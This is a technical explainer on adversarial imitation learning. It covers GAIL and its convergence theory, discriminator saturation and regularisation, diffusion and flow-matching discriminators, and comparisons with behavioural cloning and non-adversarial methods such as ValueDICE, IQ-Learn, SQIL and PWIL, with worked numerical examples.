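The speedup ranges from more than eightfold on Hopper to almost none on Walker2d. The reduction in spread between runs is more consistent. At the end of training, the distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions was less than half of DAC's on all five tasks. Adding the term to GAIL raised the average score on four of five Atari games and lowered it slightly on the fifth, Seaquest.

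The term can also lower the return while improving the imitation. With a different discriminator, based on a diffusion model, it reduced the return on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207, which is closer to the expert's 4,228.

### What the convergence theorems cover

According to Guan and colleagues, Cai and others proved in 2019 that alternating gradient steps in GAIL reach the unique saddle point when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Convergence results for more general environments mostly describe the whole series of policies that training produces rather than the last one.

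Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, prove a bound for training in which the policy and discriminator are neural networks that each take one gradient step per round. After T rounds, the shortfall from the expert's return is at most on the order of 1/√T, plus a bias from the regulariser, under every reward the discriminator's network can express. The bound applies to a mixed policy, which picks one of the T policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end.

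A mixture can be good even if none of its policies is. In a one-step task, a learner that always chose a in 80% of the rounds and always chose b in the rest would produce a mixture that matches the 80/20 expert exactly, though no single policy in it would behave like the expert. Similarly, in the x·y game, players who circle the solution have an average position close to it.

Zhang and colleagues also assume very wide networks. The width must grow as T⁶, where T is the number of training rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds and a network about 4,000 times as wide. The environment must have a particular linear structure and finitely many actions. In every round, the policy's visits must also overlap enough with the expert's to keep the density ratio from growing too large. An untrained walker that falls over immediately may not meet this condition.

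Guan and colleagues' theorems instead assume finitely many states and the strongly concave objective described earlier. The starting state's influence must also fade at a steady rate under every policy, and the algorithm must be able to draw fresh expert samples for each reward update. The regulariser that makes the objective strongly concave also adds to the error the theorem allows.

The theorems bound the average of each policy's own worst-case shortfall. This rules out the mixture of always-a and always-b, because neither policy would have a small shortfall on its own. At least one policy in the series must therefore be good, and one picked at random is good on average. But the theorems don't show which policy is good, and the final one might still be bad.

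*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning, proves a guarantee for the last policy under some learning rules, but only if the average reward function stays constant over time. A discriminator's reward changes throughout training, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### When to stop

Adversarial imitation learning produces two numbers during training, the discriminator's loss and the policy's reward, but neither measures progress. By contrast, someone training a classifier can track its error on held-out data, and someone training an image generator can look at the images.

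An untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives the same loss and reward as one trained on a policy that matches the expert exactly. During training, the discriminator's loss can rise because the policy has improved or because the discriminator has not kept up with it. The policy's reward can rise because it imitates the expert better or because it exploits errors in an outdated discriminator. In the 80/20 example, a policy that always chooses action a receives a reward of 0.96 from the discriminator fitted to the 50/50 policy, compared with 0.69 when the policy matches the expert.

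Benchmarks avoid the difficulty by measuring the true return. Most of the scores quoted so far depend on it, as does Luo and colleagues' count of the updates needed to reach 95% of the maximum. Real applications usually have no reward from which to calculate it.

One possible substitute is the distance between the policy's episodes and the demonstrations. Chirra and colleagues scored their reward formulas by the Wasserstein distance, which needs no task reward and doesn't depend on the discriminator used in training. But it depends on how one scales the state variables, since an error in torso height may matter more than the same numerical error in arm angle. It also needs enough expert data to be reliable. Luo and colleagues calculated their distance from 100 new expert trajectories, although the learner had trained on only four.

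Another option is to save policies at intervals and train a new discriminator from scratch against each one, holding back some demonstrations to test it. The less accurately the discriminator separates the held-back demonstrations from the policy's new episodes, the more closely the policy matches the expert. This takes more computation and uses up scarce demonstrations, but it tests every saved policy the same way. It could have helped on Reacher, where Luo and colleagues found that DAC's return kept spiking after it had reached the expert's level, so the quality of the final policy depended partly on when training ended.

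## What happens when the discriminator tells policy and expert apart too easily?

The theory requires a near-optimal discriminator, but even an optimal one can be useless as a reward. If the policy's samples and the expert's never overlap, the best discriminator outputs 0 on every policy sample. Samples close to the expert's then get the same reward as samples far from them, so the reward gives the policy no direction for improvement. This problem is called saturation.

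### Two learners, one score

Suppose a robot hand moves along a line and has to stop next to a cup. The expert stops between 9 and 10, with every point equally likely. One learner stops between 0 and 1, and another between 6 and 7.

| | Learner at 0 to 1 | Learner at 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the expert | 9 | 3 |
| D* on the learner's samples | 0 | 0 |
| Reward −log(1 − D*) | 0 | 0 |
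| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The second learner is much closer to success but gets the same reward.

D* has no defined value in the gap, because neither the learner nor the expert ever stops there. A neural network still outputs something in the gap, and the shape of its output determines whether the learner gets any guidance. Take the learner at 0 to 1, and let the discriminator's logit be the straight line w(x − 5), where x is the stopping point and w is the slope:

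| Slope w | Reward −log(1 − D) at 0 | Reward at 1 | Logit at 0 | Logit at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.371 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.018 | −5 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.00000000001 | 0.000000002 | −25 | −20 |

Any positive slope w classifies every sample correctly, but a steeper slope gives a lower classification loss, so w keeps growing during training. Meanwhile, GAIL's reward for moving from 0 to 1 shrinks to almost nothing.

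The plain logit does not flatten in this way, because the difference between its values at the two points grows with w. But real discriminators need not be linear. If a flexible network outputs the same very low logit over the learner's whole range and rises only in the gap, changing the reward formula doesn't help.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues tested the extreme case on a simulated robot arm by replacing the discriminator with an oracle that returned 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. When the task was to lift a block, the learner's return levelled off at about half that of their own method. With two extra blocks on the table, it averaged less than 5 out of a possible 200. The learner probably had some success on the simpler task because its replay buffer also held the expert's frames. Those frames had a reward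 of 1, so the value function could learn to assign higher values to states that lead towards them.

### Why the two become easy to separate

An untrained policy is easy to recognise because it behaves differently from the expert. For example, a walker that falls over immediately produces postures the expert never shows. This kind of separation disappears as the policy improves, provided that the reward gives it some direction in the meantime. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggested, helped very little in most environments, even though it seems an obvious way to avoid the problem. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after training began, because the discriminator and the value function were still random.

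A discriminator can also memorise the recordings, as it could with the 200 Hopper pairs. Testing it on demonstrations held back from training reveals this. Żołna and colleagues collected 25 extra demonstrations of the lifting task with distracting blocks. As a version of GAIL trained, its discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the extra ones, meaning that it classified new expert behaviour as the learner's.

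Finally, the expert's samples may differ from the learner's in ways that have nothing to do with the task, such as the lighting, the colour of the gripper or the size of the motor commands. These differences matter more as the policy improves, because once behaviour no longer separates the two, the discriminator can reduce its loss only by using them. Unlike an image generator, which controls every pixel of its output, a robot often has no control over the background.

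In the earlier 80/20 example, GAIL's reward is 0.62 higher for a than for b when the policy picks them equally often. Now suppose the expert's gripper looks dark in 99% of frames and the learner's looks light in 99%, whichever action they choose. In a light frame, the colour adds log(1/99) = −4.60 to the logit. The logits for a and b drop from 0.47 and −0.92 to −4.13 and −5.51, where GAIL's reward is nearly flat. Averaged over all frames, the reward for a is now only 0.026 higher than for b. In the 1% of frames where the learner's gripper looks dark, the reward jumps to between 3.7 and 5.1, which adds noise.

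The plain logit still differs by 1.39 between the two actions, so in theory it would be a better reward here. In practice, a discriminator that can already classify nearly every frame by colour would barely reduce its loss by learning about the actions.

### Teaching the discriminator what to ignore

Żołna and colleagues' remedy, TRAIL, uses frames in which the expert and the learner differ only in irrelevant ways. They take the first ten frames of each episode, when neither has done much towards the task. If G is the usual discriminator objective, computed on a set of frames, TRAIL's discriminator maximises

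G(ordinary frames) − G(early frames)

The second term penalises the discriminator for telling the expert's early frames from the policy's. It applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, because otherwise the discriminator could score well by swapping the labels.

Someone has to find frames that contain the irrelevant features and nothing relevant, but doesn't have to list those features. Frames from a random policy, run in both the expert's and the learner's setting, worked about as well as early frames. Using more than 20 early frames gradually lowered performance, presumably because later frames begin to show the task.

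TRAIL also restarts the learner's episode early if the discriminator's output stays above the episode's running median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can continue to associate it with the expert.

The learners had 100 human demonstrations per task, without actions. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four main tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Ordinary GAIL failed. GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on all four and failed completely at insertion.

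A further test added two blocks unrelated to the task. The table gives the best average return, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Data augmentation means randomly distorting the images, for example by changing their brightness or cropping them.

| Task | Data augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift, two extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
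| Lift, two extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

GAIL's discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. GAIL did much better when the learner's training episodes began with the blocks in those same positions. General restraints on the discriminator can't solve this problem, because the discriminator has to locate the block the arm should lift and could then locate the others too. The last row shows that TRAIL isn't enough by itself either.

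*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) also separates features that matter from spurious ones. One version of its approach needs varied demonstrations, such as demonstrations pooled from several sources. If a feature distinguishes the expert in one source but not in another, it probably isn't part of the task.

### Four ways to restrain the discriminator

A **gradient penalty** adds the following term to the discriminator's loss:

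λ × average of (‖∇ₓ ℓ(x)‖ − k)²

Here ∇ₓ ℓ(x) is the slope of the logit with respect to the input, k is the target slope and λ is the penalty strength. Implementations usually measure the slope at random points between expert samples and policy samples.

**Spectral normalisation** limits the slope through the network's weights. It divides each layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), which is the most that the layer can stretch any input:

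W → W/σ(W)

With common activation functions, the logits of two inputs can then differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. In the cup example, the best discriminator with this limit gives the learner at 0 to 1 a logit of −5 to −4, and the learner at 6 to 7 a logit of −2 to −1. The nearer learner now gets a higher reward, and both can increase their reward by moving towards the cup.

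Limiting the slope therefore helps an untrained policy and discourages memorisation, because the output can't jump from 1 to 0 between neighbouring postures. Wasserstein discriminators, including the one that works in a learned state space, limit the slope for the same reason. But limiting the slope doesn't stop the discriminator from using irrelevant differences between policy and expert. Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalisation helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when there were extra blocks.

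An **information bottleneck** makes the discriminator work from a noisy code z instead of the original sample x. An encoder q(z|x) produces the code, and training requires that

average of KL( q(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ≤ I_c

where r(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, and I_c is a limit on how much information the code carries about the sample. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's codes and the policy's equals the information a code gives about its label, so it can't exceed I_c either. With I_c = 0.5, the divergence stays below its maximum of 0.69 and perfect classification is impossible.

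The bottleneck makes memorisation harder, because details of individual recordings take a lot of information to encode. It may also remove weak irrelevant features. But a gripper colour that identifies the expert in every frame takes little information to encode and is very useful for classification, so the bottleneck probably won't remove it.

The last method treats the policy's samples as **unlabelled** instead of as negatives. Once a policy improves, many of its samples are as good as the expert's, and an ordinary discriminator has to find some excuse for rejecting them. Suppose instead that a share η of the policy's samples is expert-like and the rest is bad. The average loss on the bad samples, which nobody can observe separately, follows by subtraction. This gives the discriminator loss

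−η E_E[log D] − E_π[log(1 − D)] + η E_E[log(1 − D)]

where E_E and E_π are averages over the expert's and the policy's samples. Wherever the expert's share η ρ_E is smaller than ρ_π, the optimal output is

D* = η ρ_E/ρ_π

When the policy matches the expert, D* is η instead of 1/2. So with η = 0.7, the discriminator can give good policy samples a high score without having to detect irrelevant differences.

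This method doesn't help an untrained policy, which has not yet produced any expert-like samples. It can also make memorisation worse, because the last term falls without limit as D approaches 1 on the recordings. A bounded version stops the sum of the last two terms from falling below a floor.

### What half a million training runs showed

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a 2021 paper from Google Research, compares these and other choices across more than 500,000 trained agents, using four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven discriminator regularisers. Five of the environments were simulated walking, running and hopping robots. In the other three, a simulated five-fingered robot hand had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained policy and one with demonstrations from people.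 Each agent learned from 11 demonstrations, reduced to every twentieth state-action pair.

In the main experiments, the team drew every setting at random for each run instead of varying one and fixing the rest. They then compared the 95th-percentile score for each option, roughly what someone could expect from the best of 13 random combinations. The score averaged performance over all of training, so it favoured methods that learned quickly.

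Spectral normalisation did best overall, but gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly behind. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small, are standard in supervised learning, but the team had not seen either used in adversarial imitation before. Regularisers made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where results were excellent without them. They mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks. An earlier study had concluded that a gradient penalty was necessary when learning from stored samples, but it tested only easier tasks, with a single combination of settings.

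The discriminator's learning rate also mattered. Without a regulariser, the best rate was one millionth, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. It was also one millionth with the unlabelled-samples loss and with an entropy bonus, neither of which restricts the network itself. A discriminator that learns slowly has less opportunity to overfit, so a low learning rate may partly replace a regulariser. This doesn't fit easily with the theory, which requires the discriminator to stay near its optimum.

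Several conclusions changed when the demonstrations came from humans instead of trained policies. Regularisers helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. In the final comparison, using the best settings found, the unlabelled-samples loss beat spectral normalisation on both tasks with human demonstrations. Hiding the actions from the discriminator also improved results, although including them had helped on most tasks with demonstrations from trained policies.

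The team suspects that timing explains the result with actions. People could end a demonstration whenever they liked, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have had to make similar movements at a different speed. The discriminator would then have been able to identify the learner from its actions, however well it did the task.

They offer a similar explanation for why GAIL's reward did better than the plain logit on human data. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite when exact imitation is impossible, whereas the logit minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can be infinite in that case. Both explanations rest on results from two tasks, and some of the hammer demonstrations may have been failures.

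Later results don't support a fixed ranking of regularisers. In Chirra and colleagues' tests on miniature Atari games, spectral normalisation gave GAIL its lowest score.

### Diffusion and flow-matching discriminators

The 2021 comparison found that discriminators with a single hidden layer worked best. More recent methods use much more complex networks. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lai, Wang and colleagues) builds the discriminator from a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. Diffusion training adds random noise to an example and teaches the network to predict that noise. The network predicts the noise more accurately for examples like those it was trained on, so a larger error indicates a more unusual example.

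Their method, DRAIL, adds noise to a state-action pair and has the network predict it under two labels, "expert" and "policy". If L_E and L_π are the squared errors under those labels, the discriminator is

D(s,a) = sigmoid(L_π − L_E)

For instance, errors of 0.3 under the expert label and 1.1 under the policy label give a logit of 0.8, so the discriminator's output D is 0.69. DRAIL uses the logit as the reward and trains the network on the usual classification loss. DRAIL uses one random noise level per estimate because running the full denoising process for every reward would take too long.

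Blurring may explain why the reward is smoother. Suppose a learner always stops at 0 and the expert always stops at 10. Their positions never coincide, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each makes their distributions overlap. The optimal logit for the noisy positions is 0.4x − 2, which rises steadily from the learner to the expert. This smoothing is only a tendency, because DRAIL's classification loss can still push the difference between its two errors to extremes.

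Lai and colleagues plotted the discriminators' outputs for a problem with one state variable and one action. GAIL's discriminator overfitted the expert's points and gave poor guidance elsewhere, while DRAIL's output fell gradually with distance from them. They also compared the methods on six tasks, including moving a block with a robot arm, walking, and driving a racing car from images. On every task, DRAIL matched or beat the best of the other methods. With about a tenth of the demonstrations for the arm task, it still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the other adversarial methods fell below 50%.

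Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, use flow matching, which learns how to move from random noise to realistic examples. Let x₁ be a state-action pair and x₀ random noise. At a random point on the straight line between them,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

the network v predicts the direction x₁ − x₀. Its average squared error under a label c serves as a distance:

Dist(s,a|c) = average of ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

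The logit is the distance under the policy label minus the distance under the expert label, as in DRAIL.

A more expressive discriminator can also memorise more. Wan and colleagues warn that theirs can easily overfit the expert's data and then give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. They therefore use the same network to generate expert-like actions a_G and subtract

β × average of ‖a_π − a_G‖²

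from the policy's objective, where a_π is the policy's own action. When the arm had to pick up a block, values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for β all did better than 0, so the discriminator isn't responsible for the whole of the method's success.

Their comparison also retested DRAIL and VAIL, a version of GAIL with an information bottleneck, which the 2021 comparison left out. The first four columns show success rates and the last two show returns, all averaged over four training runs.

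| Method | Ant to goal | Maze | Rotate block in hand | Pick up block | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 65% | 69% | 93% | 28% | 2,922 | 1,698 |
| VAIL | 77% | 64% | 57% | 85% | 2,878 | 1,157 |
| DRAIL | 71% | 78% | 78% | 71% | 3,183 | 3,123 |
| FM-IRL | 82% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 3,359 | 4,164 |

DRAIL beat GAIL on five of the six tasks, which supports Lai and colleagues' results, but it did worse at rotating a block. VAIL's bottleneck helped on only two tasks. The block-rotation averages for VAIL and DRAIL are unreliable because their success rates had standard deviations of about 30 percentage points. FM-IRL scored highest of the four methods on every task and varied less between runs.

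An overlapping team has since revised the method. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a temperature of 0.1 that is meant to keep D away from 0 and 1. The printed formula divides the distances by 0.1, which would instead push D towards those extremes. For example, a logit of 0.8 would become 8, raising D from 0.69 to 0.9997. *FM-IRL* lists the same 0.1 as a scale factor on the distance, so the code probably multiplies by it. The newer paper also repeats the older one's scores for learning from imperfect experts, so it isn't an independent test of the approach.

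### A balanced discriminator and a poor player

Restraining the discriminator can keep its accuracy close to 50%, but this doesn't mean that the policy resembles the expert. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move pegs with magnets beneath the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Training was numerically stable over about five million steps of practice. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60% and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a discriminator that always outputs one half.

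The policy nevertheless played badly, drifting passively towards the centre of the board. In games against itself, it scored 0.116 goals per episode, barely more than the 0.102 of a cloned policy. It also made the mistake of letting a peg end up in a goal in 20% of its episodes, compared with 16% for the cloned policy. It outscored the cloned policy when they played each other, but the cloned policy was weak too.

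The policy and the expert behaved very differently, despite the discriminator's low accuracy. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the trained policy's were at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator received the actions, so a threshold on commanded speed would have separated almost every sample. One likely reason the discriminator didn't separate them is that Sohm and colleagues froze it whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples rose above 75%.

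The discriminator had still learned that expert players stay near the ball. When Sohm and colleagues took expert samples and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, the logit fell steadily as the distance grew. But it ranged only from 0.09 to 0.00, which corresponds to D between 0.52 and 0.50. With GAIL's usual reward, staying close to the ball would add at most 0.046 per step to the 0.69 that the policy would get anyway.

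Sohm and colleagues don't claim that this narrow range caused the poor play, because the difference in speed limits could also have affected the reward. They also evaluated only one trained GAIL policy. Limiting the policy to 0.2 metres per second would make the speed limits equal and keep the commands within the range for which the simulator's motor model was fitted to the physical robot.

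## When is it better than behavioural cloning or matching without an adversary?

Adversarial imitation can learn from few expert demonstrations, but it needs a lot of practice in the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues note that on most of the standard simulated robot tasks, GAIL could learn from 200 expert transitions but needed up to 25 million steps of practice. Behavioural cloning needs none. For a robot that chooses 50 actions per second, 200 transitions are four seconds of demonstration, while 25 million steps are nearly six days of continuous movement. Reusing old samples cuts the practice about tenfold, to 14 hours. At that rate of 50 actions per second, one extra hour of demonstrations would give cloning another 180,000 state-action pairs.

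Adversarial training makes most sense when the learner can easily practise a lot, as in a fast simulator, or when the expert can't supply more data. It is also an option when the recordings lack actions, which rules out ordinary behavioural cloning.

### Thinned demonstrations

The early comparisons made cloning look worse than it would in most real projects. Ho and Ermon kept only every 20th step of each expert trajectory, so 1,000 steps became 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov and colleagues copied this procedure and say it is meant to make imitation harder. They also say that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is given full trajectories. Ho and Ermon also held back 30% of the pairs to decide when to stop training the cloned policy, so with 200 pairs it learned from 140.

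A simple example shows how much thinning can matter. Suppose a walker has 19 upright postures, all equally likely at every step until it falls. In each posture, one of two actions keeps it upright and the other makes it fall permanently. A full recording of 1,000 steps almost certainly includes all 19 postures, so cloning learns the right action in each. A thinned recording of 50 steps misses 1.3 postures on average. If the policy has to guess in just one posture, the walker falls after 38 steps on average. Real postures resemble one another, so a neural network can often do better than guessing.

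*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) supports the same conclusion. With complete recordings, cloning nearly matched the expert once the researchers added weight decay, one of the regularisers that also help discriminators.

Thinning demonstrations is still standard practice. Chirra and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations per task and kept every 20th transition, so their evolved reward's large lead over cloning on four robot tasks was measured on thinned data. Such data may fairly represent an expert who demonstrates only a few situations, but a robotics team rarely has a reason to discard 95% of its recordings.

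The cloned policies in these tests were also simple. Foster and colleagues note that cloning now often uses policies that can represent several ways of acting in the same state. Beating Ho and Ermon's small cloned networks is weak evidence of how adversarial training would compare with those policies.

### How the error grows with the length of the task

Under the classical bound, a cloned policy's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length T. Foster and colleagues prove a linear bound under certain conditions by counting mistakes per episode instead of per step.

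If the expert and the learner start from the same state, they visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. After a disagreement, the learner loses at most R, the largest possible total reward, so its expected shortfall is at most R times the chance of a disagreement.

The recordings control that chance directly. A candidate policy that would disagree with the expert in a tenth of episodes has a 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% chance of agreeing with all of 50 recordings, whether an episode has 100 steps or 1,000. For a deterministic expert and M candidate policies, Foster and colleagues show that cloning with the logarithmic loss has, with probability 1 − δ,

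shortfall ≤ 8R log(2M/δ)/n

where n is the number of recordings. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly.

Quadratic dependence on T can return in several ways. If the policy has a separate rule for each time step, log M grows with T. If no candidate matches the expert, and the best one errs with probability ε per step, the shortfall can again be on the order of T²ε. With a partly random expert, the number of recordings needed is quadratic in T in the worst case, but linear if no single action changes the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, on closing brackets in the right order, cloned policies did get worse as sequences got longer. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

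The bound is also uninformative with few recordings. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound needs 140 recordings to fall below the total reward. It therefore can't be used to judge learning from one or four recordings, where GAIL looked strongest.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, analyse that case. Their learner matches the expert's state-action visits at each time step, measuring the mismatch by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences. They assume finitely many states, a deterministic expert, and a learner that already knows the environment's transition probabilities, which leaves out the cost of practice. In their main class of tasks, as in the model above, a wrong action leads to permanent failure. With S states and n recordings, the shortfall is then at most on the order of

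min(1, √(S/n))

for any T. A policy that could lose 1,000 points by failing at the start loses only about one.

Their two-step example shows how. We can picture a walker with two upright postures, A and B. It is equally likely to start in either, and equally likely to be in either after the expert's action. Both available recordings start in A. The recordings don't show what to do in B at the first step, so the cloned policy chooses at random there. As a result, the walker falls in a quarter of episodes and loses an average of 0.5 points out of 2.

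The matching learner can find the right action in B even though it has never seen the expert there. No recording starts in B, so the learner's action there doesn't affect its mismatch at the first step. But both recordings show the expert upright at the second step. If the learner chooses the wrong action in B with probability β, it is on the ground at the second step with probability β/2, which raises the mismatch at that step by β. Minimising the mismatch therefore leads it to choose the right action. Only the last step has no later step where a mistake would show up, so a loss of up to one point remains.

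Xu and colleagues also ran both methods on a task with 19 good states, one bad state and 1,000 steps. With one recording, cloning lost 998.9 points and matching lost 0.7. This exaggerates the weakness of cloning, because their cloned policy had a separate rule for every time step and saw only one of the 19 good states at each step. The right action was the same throughout, so if the good states were about equally common, a cloned policy with one rule for all steps would almost certainly have learned the task perfectly from the same recording.

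Their results on Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, are harder to dismiss. With one expert trajectory, the shortfall in return was:

| Episode length | Cloning | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Matching has no such advantage in every task. Xu and colleagues construct others in which each state leads only to itself. Nothing that happens later depends on the current action, so later visits can't reveal a mistake, and the shortfall grows linearly with T. The bounds are easier to compare as the number of recordings needed to bring the shortfall down to ε, for ε below 1 and leaving out constants:

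| Learner and conditions | Recordings needed |
|---|---|
| Cloning, separate rule for each step, deterministic expert | T²S/ε |
| Cloning, one rule for all steps, deterministic expert | T log M/ε |
| Cloning, one rule for all steps, random expert, worst case | T² log M/ε² |
| Matching in a known environment, worst case | T²S/ε² |
| Matching in a known environment, mistakes are permanent | S/ε² |

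In the worst case, matching needs at least as many recordings as cloning does. But matching has a large advantage when mistakes have lasting, visible consequences, as when a hopping robot falls. The lack of such consequences may also explain why cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, where the arm can't fall and can correct a poor movement.

The advantage also doesn't depend on a neural discriminator. Xu and colleagues found that GAIL and the older apprenticeship methods performed about as well as their total-variation method in the tasks with permanent failure. These learners all match the expert's visits and can predict or observe where their own actions lead, and there are ways to do that without an adversary.

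### Replacing the discriminator with a value function

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson presented in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), removes the separate reward. It starts from a formula for the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

−KL(ρ_π, ρ_E) = min over x of [ log E_E[exp x(s,a)] − E_π[x(s,a)] ]

Here E_E and E_π are averages over the expert's and the policy's visits, and x serves as the discriminator. At the minimum, x is the negative of the optimal logit, up to a constant. Estimating E_π takes more work because it needs new samples whenever the policy changes.

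The method therefore changes variables, writing x as

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ × average of ν(s′,a′)

where ν is a new function to learn, s′ is the next state and the policy chooses a′. Adding x up along one of the policy's episodes, with discounting, cancels every ν except the first. The second average becomes (1 − γ) times the average of ν(s₀,a₀), where s₀ is a starting state and a₀ the policy's action there. In principle, the learner can now calculate everything from the expert's transitions and the starting states. But ν still minimises an objective that the policy maximises, so ValueDICE keeps an adversary even though it has no discriminator.

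With a single expert trajectory, ValueDICE matched or outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic on all the simulated robots except Walker2d, where it was slightly worse. Behavioural cloning usually couldn't recover the expert's behaviour from one trajectory, but it could from ten.

Li and colleagues argue that ValueDICE without practice can reduce to cloning. We can see why if ν has a separate value for each state-action pair. Suppose the policy would choose an action a′ that the expert didn't take in a recorded state s′. Then no recorded pair limits ν(s′,a′). Raising that value, along with the values earlier in the recording, lowers the objective without limit. The policy can prevent this only by choosing the expert's action in every recorded state, which is what cloning trains it to do.

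By the same argument, ValueDICE should do badly on thinned recordings. Most next states then have no recorded state-action pair of their own, so nothing restrains ν there, whatever the policy does. Li and colleagues found that ValueDICE doesn't work on thinned recordings. Its early success therefore depended on complete recordings, where well-regularised cloning performs nearly as well.

ValueDICE's performance may also depend on which reinforcement learning algorithm trained the expert. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), which introduces a rival method, tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah. ValueDICE learned efficiently from a TRPO expert's demonstrations, but with a DDPG expert it stopped improving after 50,000 steps and never reached the expert's level.

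IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning) goes further and removes the contest altogether. As Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, describe it, a single function Q(s,a) represents both the policy and the reward. Define

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

This π is the best policy, counting reward plus entropy, for the reward r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × average of V(s′). In the inverse reinforcement learning problem from which GAIL began, the inner search for the best policy is then unnecessary, because its value is simply the average of V(s₀). The learner only has to maximise

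E_E[ Q(s,a) − γV(s′) ] − average of V(s₀)

where E_E now adds up the expert's discounted visits. The V terms cancel along the expert's trajectories, much as shaping rewards do, and leave E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)]. That is the expert's average log π(a|s), so without a regulariser we are back at cloning with the logarithmic loss. What separates IQ-Learn from cloning is a penalty on the reward that Q implies. It discourages large rewards and so ties the values of successive states together.

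Chirra and colleagues call the results for ValueDICE and IQ-Learn mixed, citing comparisons in which adversarial methods did as well or better. They add that both are harder to adapt to state-only examples. IQ-Learn also did poorly in their own tests, though those tests used thinned demonstrations.

### Fixing the reward in advance

Another family of methods chooses a reward before training and never updates it. The simplest, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), gives every recorded expert step a reward of 1 and every learner step a reward of 0, and trains the learner on both with an ordinary value-based algorithm.

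This removes the classifier, but its output comes back in another form. If the data contains equal numbers of expert and learner samples, the average reward for a pair is the expert's share of it,

ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_buffer)

where ρ_buffer is the distribution of the learner's stored steps. That is the optimal discriminator's output D*. A value function fitted to averages therefore receives a reward that falls as the learner improves, without anyone training an adversary. In a continuous environment, exact pairs hardly ever repeat, and the method depends on the value network treating similar pairs alike. Żołna and colleagues' oracle, which fell well short of their adversarial method, worked in much the same way.

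Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) uses a fixed reward based on distance. After each step, it matches the learner's state and action to the nearest expert samples not yet used up in that episode, and gives less reward the farther away they are. In the earlier cup example, the hand that stops between 6 and 7 now scores better than the one that stops between 0 and 1. Using up samples stops the learner from collecting reward by lingering in a single expert posture. The distance can leave out actions, so state-only examples are enough. But like any such distance, it depends on how one scales the state variables.

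One could also fit a model of the expert's behaviour and reward the policy for behaviour to which the model assigns high probability. This fails if the policy maximises only that reward. In the 80/20 example, it would always choose a, because the model gives a the higher probability. Adding the policy's entropy with weight 1 fixes this, because the objective becomes the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence from policy to expert, which is highest at 80/20.

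Boborzi and colleagues apply this idea to state-only examples. Their method, SOIL-TDM, fits a density model μ_E(s′|s) to the expert's transitions before training. During practice it fits two more models to the learner's data: the environment's dynamics p(s′|s,a) and the learner's inverse dynamics π′(a|s,s′). The reward is

log μ_E(s′|s) + log π′(a|s,s′) − log p(s′|s,a)

and the policy also receives its entropy. By Bayes' rule, the last two terms and the entropy together equal minus the log of the learner's own transition probability. The policy therefore maximises a log density ratio, as it does with a logit reward. But SOIL-TDM fits each density separately, and all its updates aim to reduce the same divergence.

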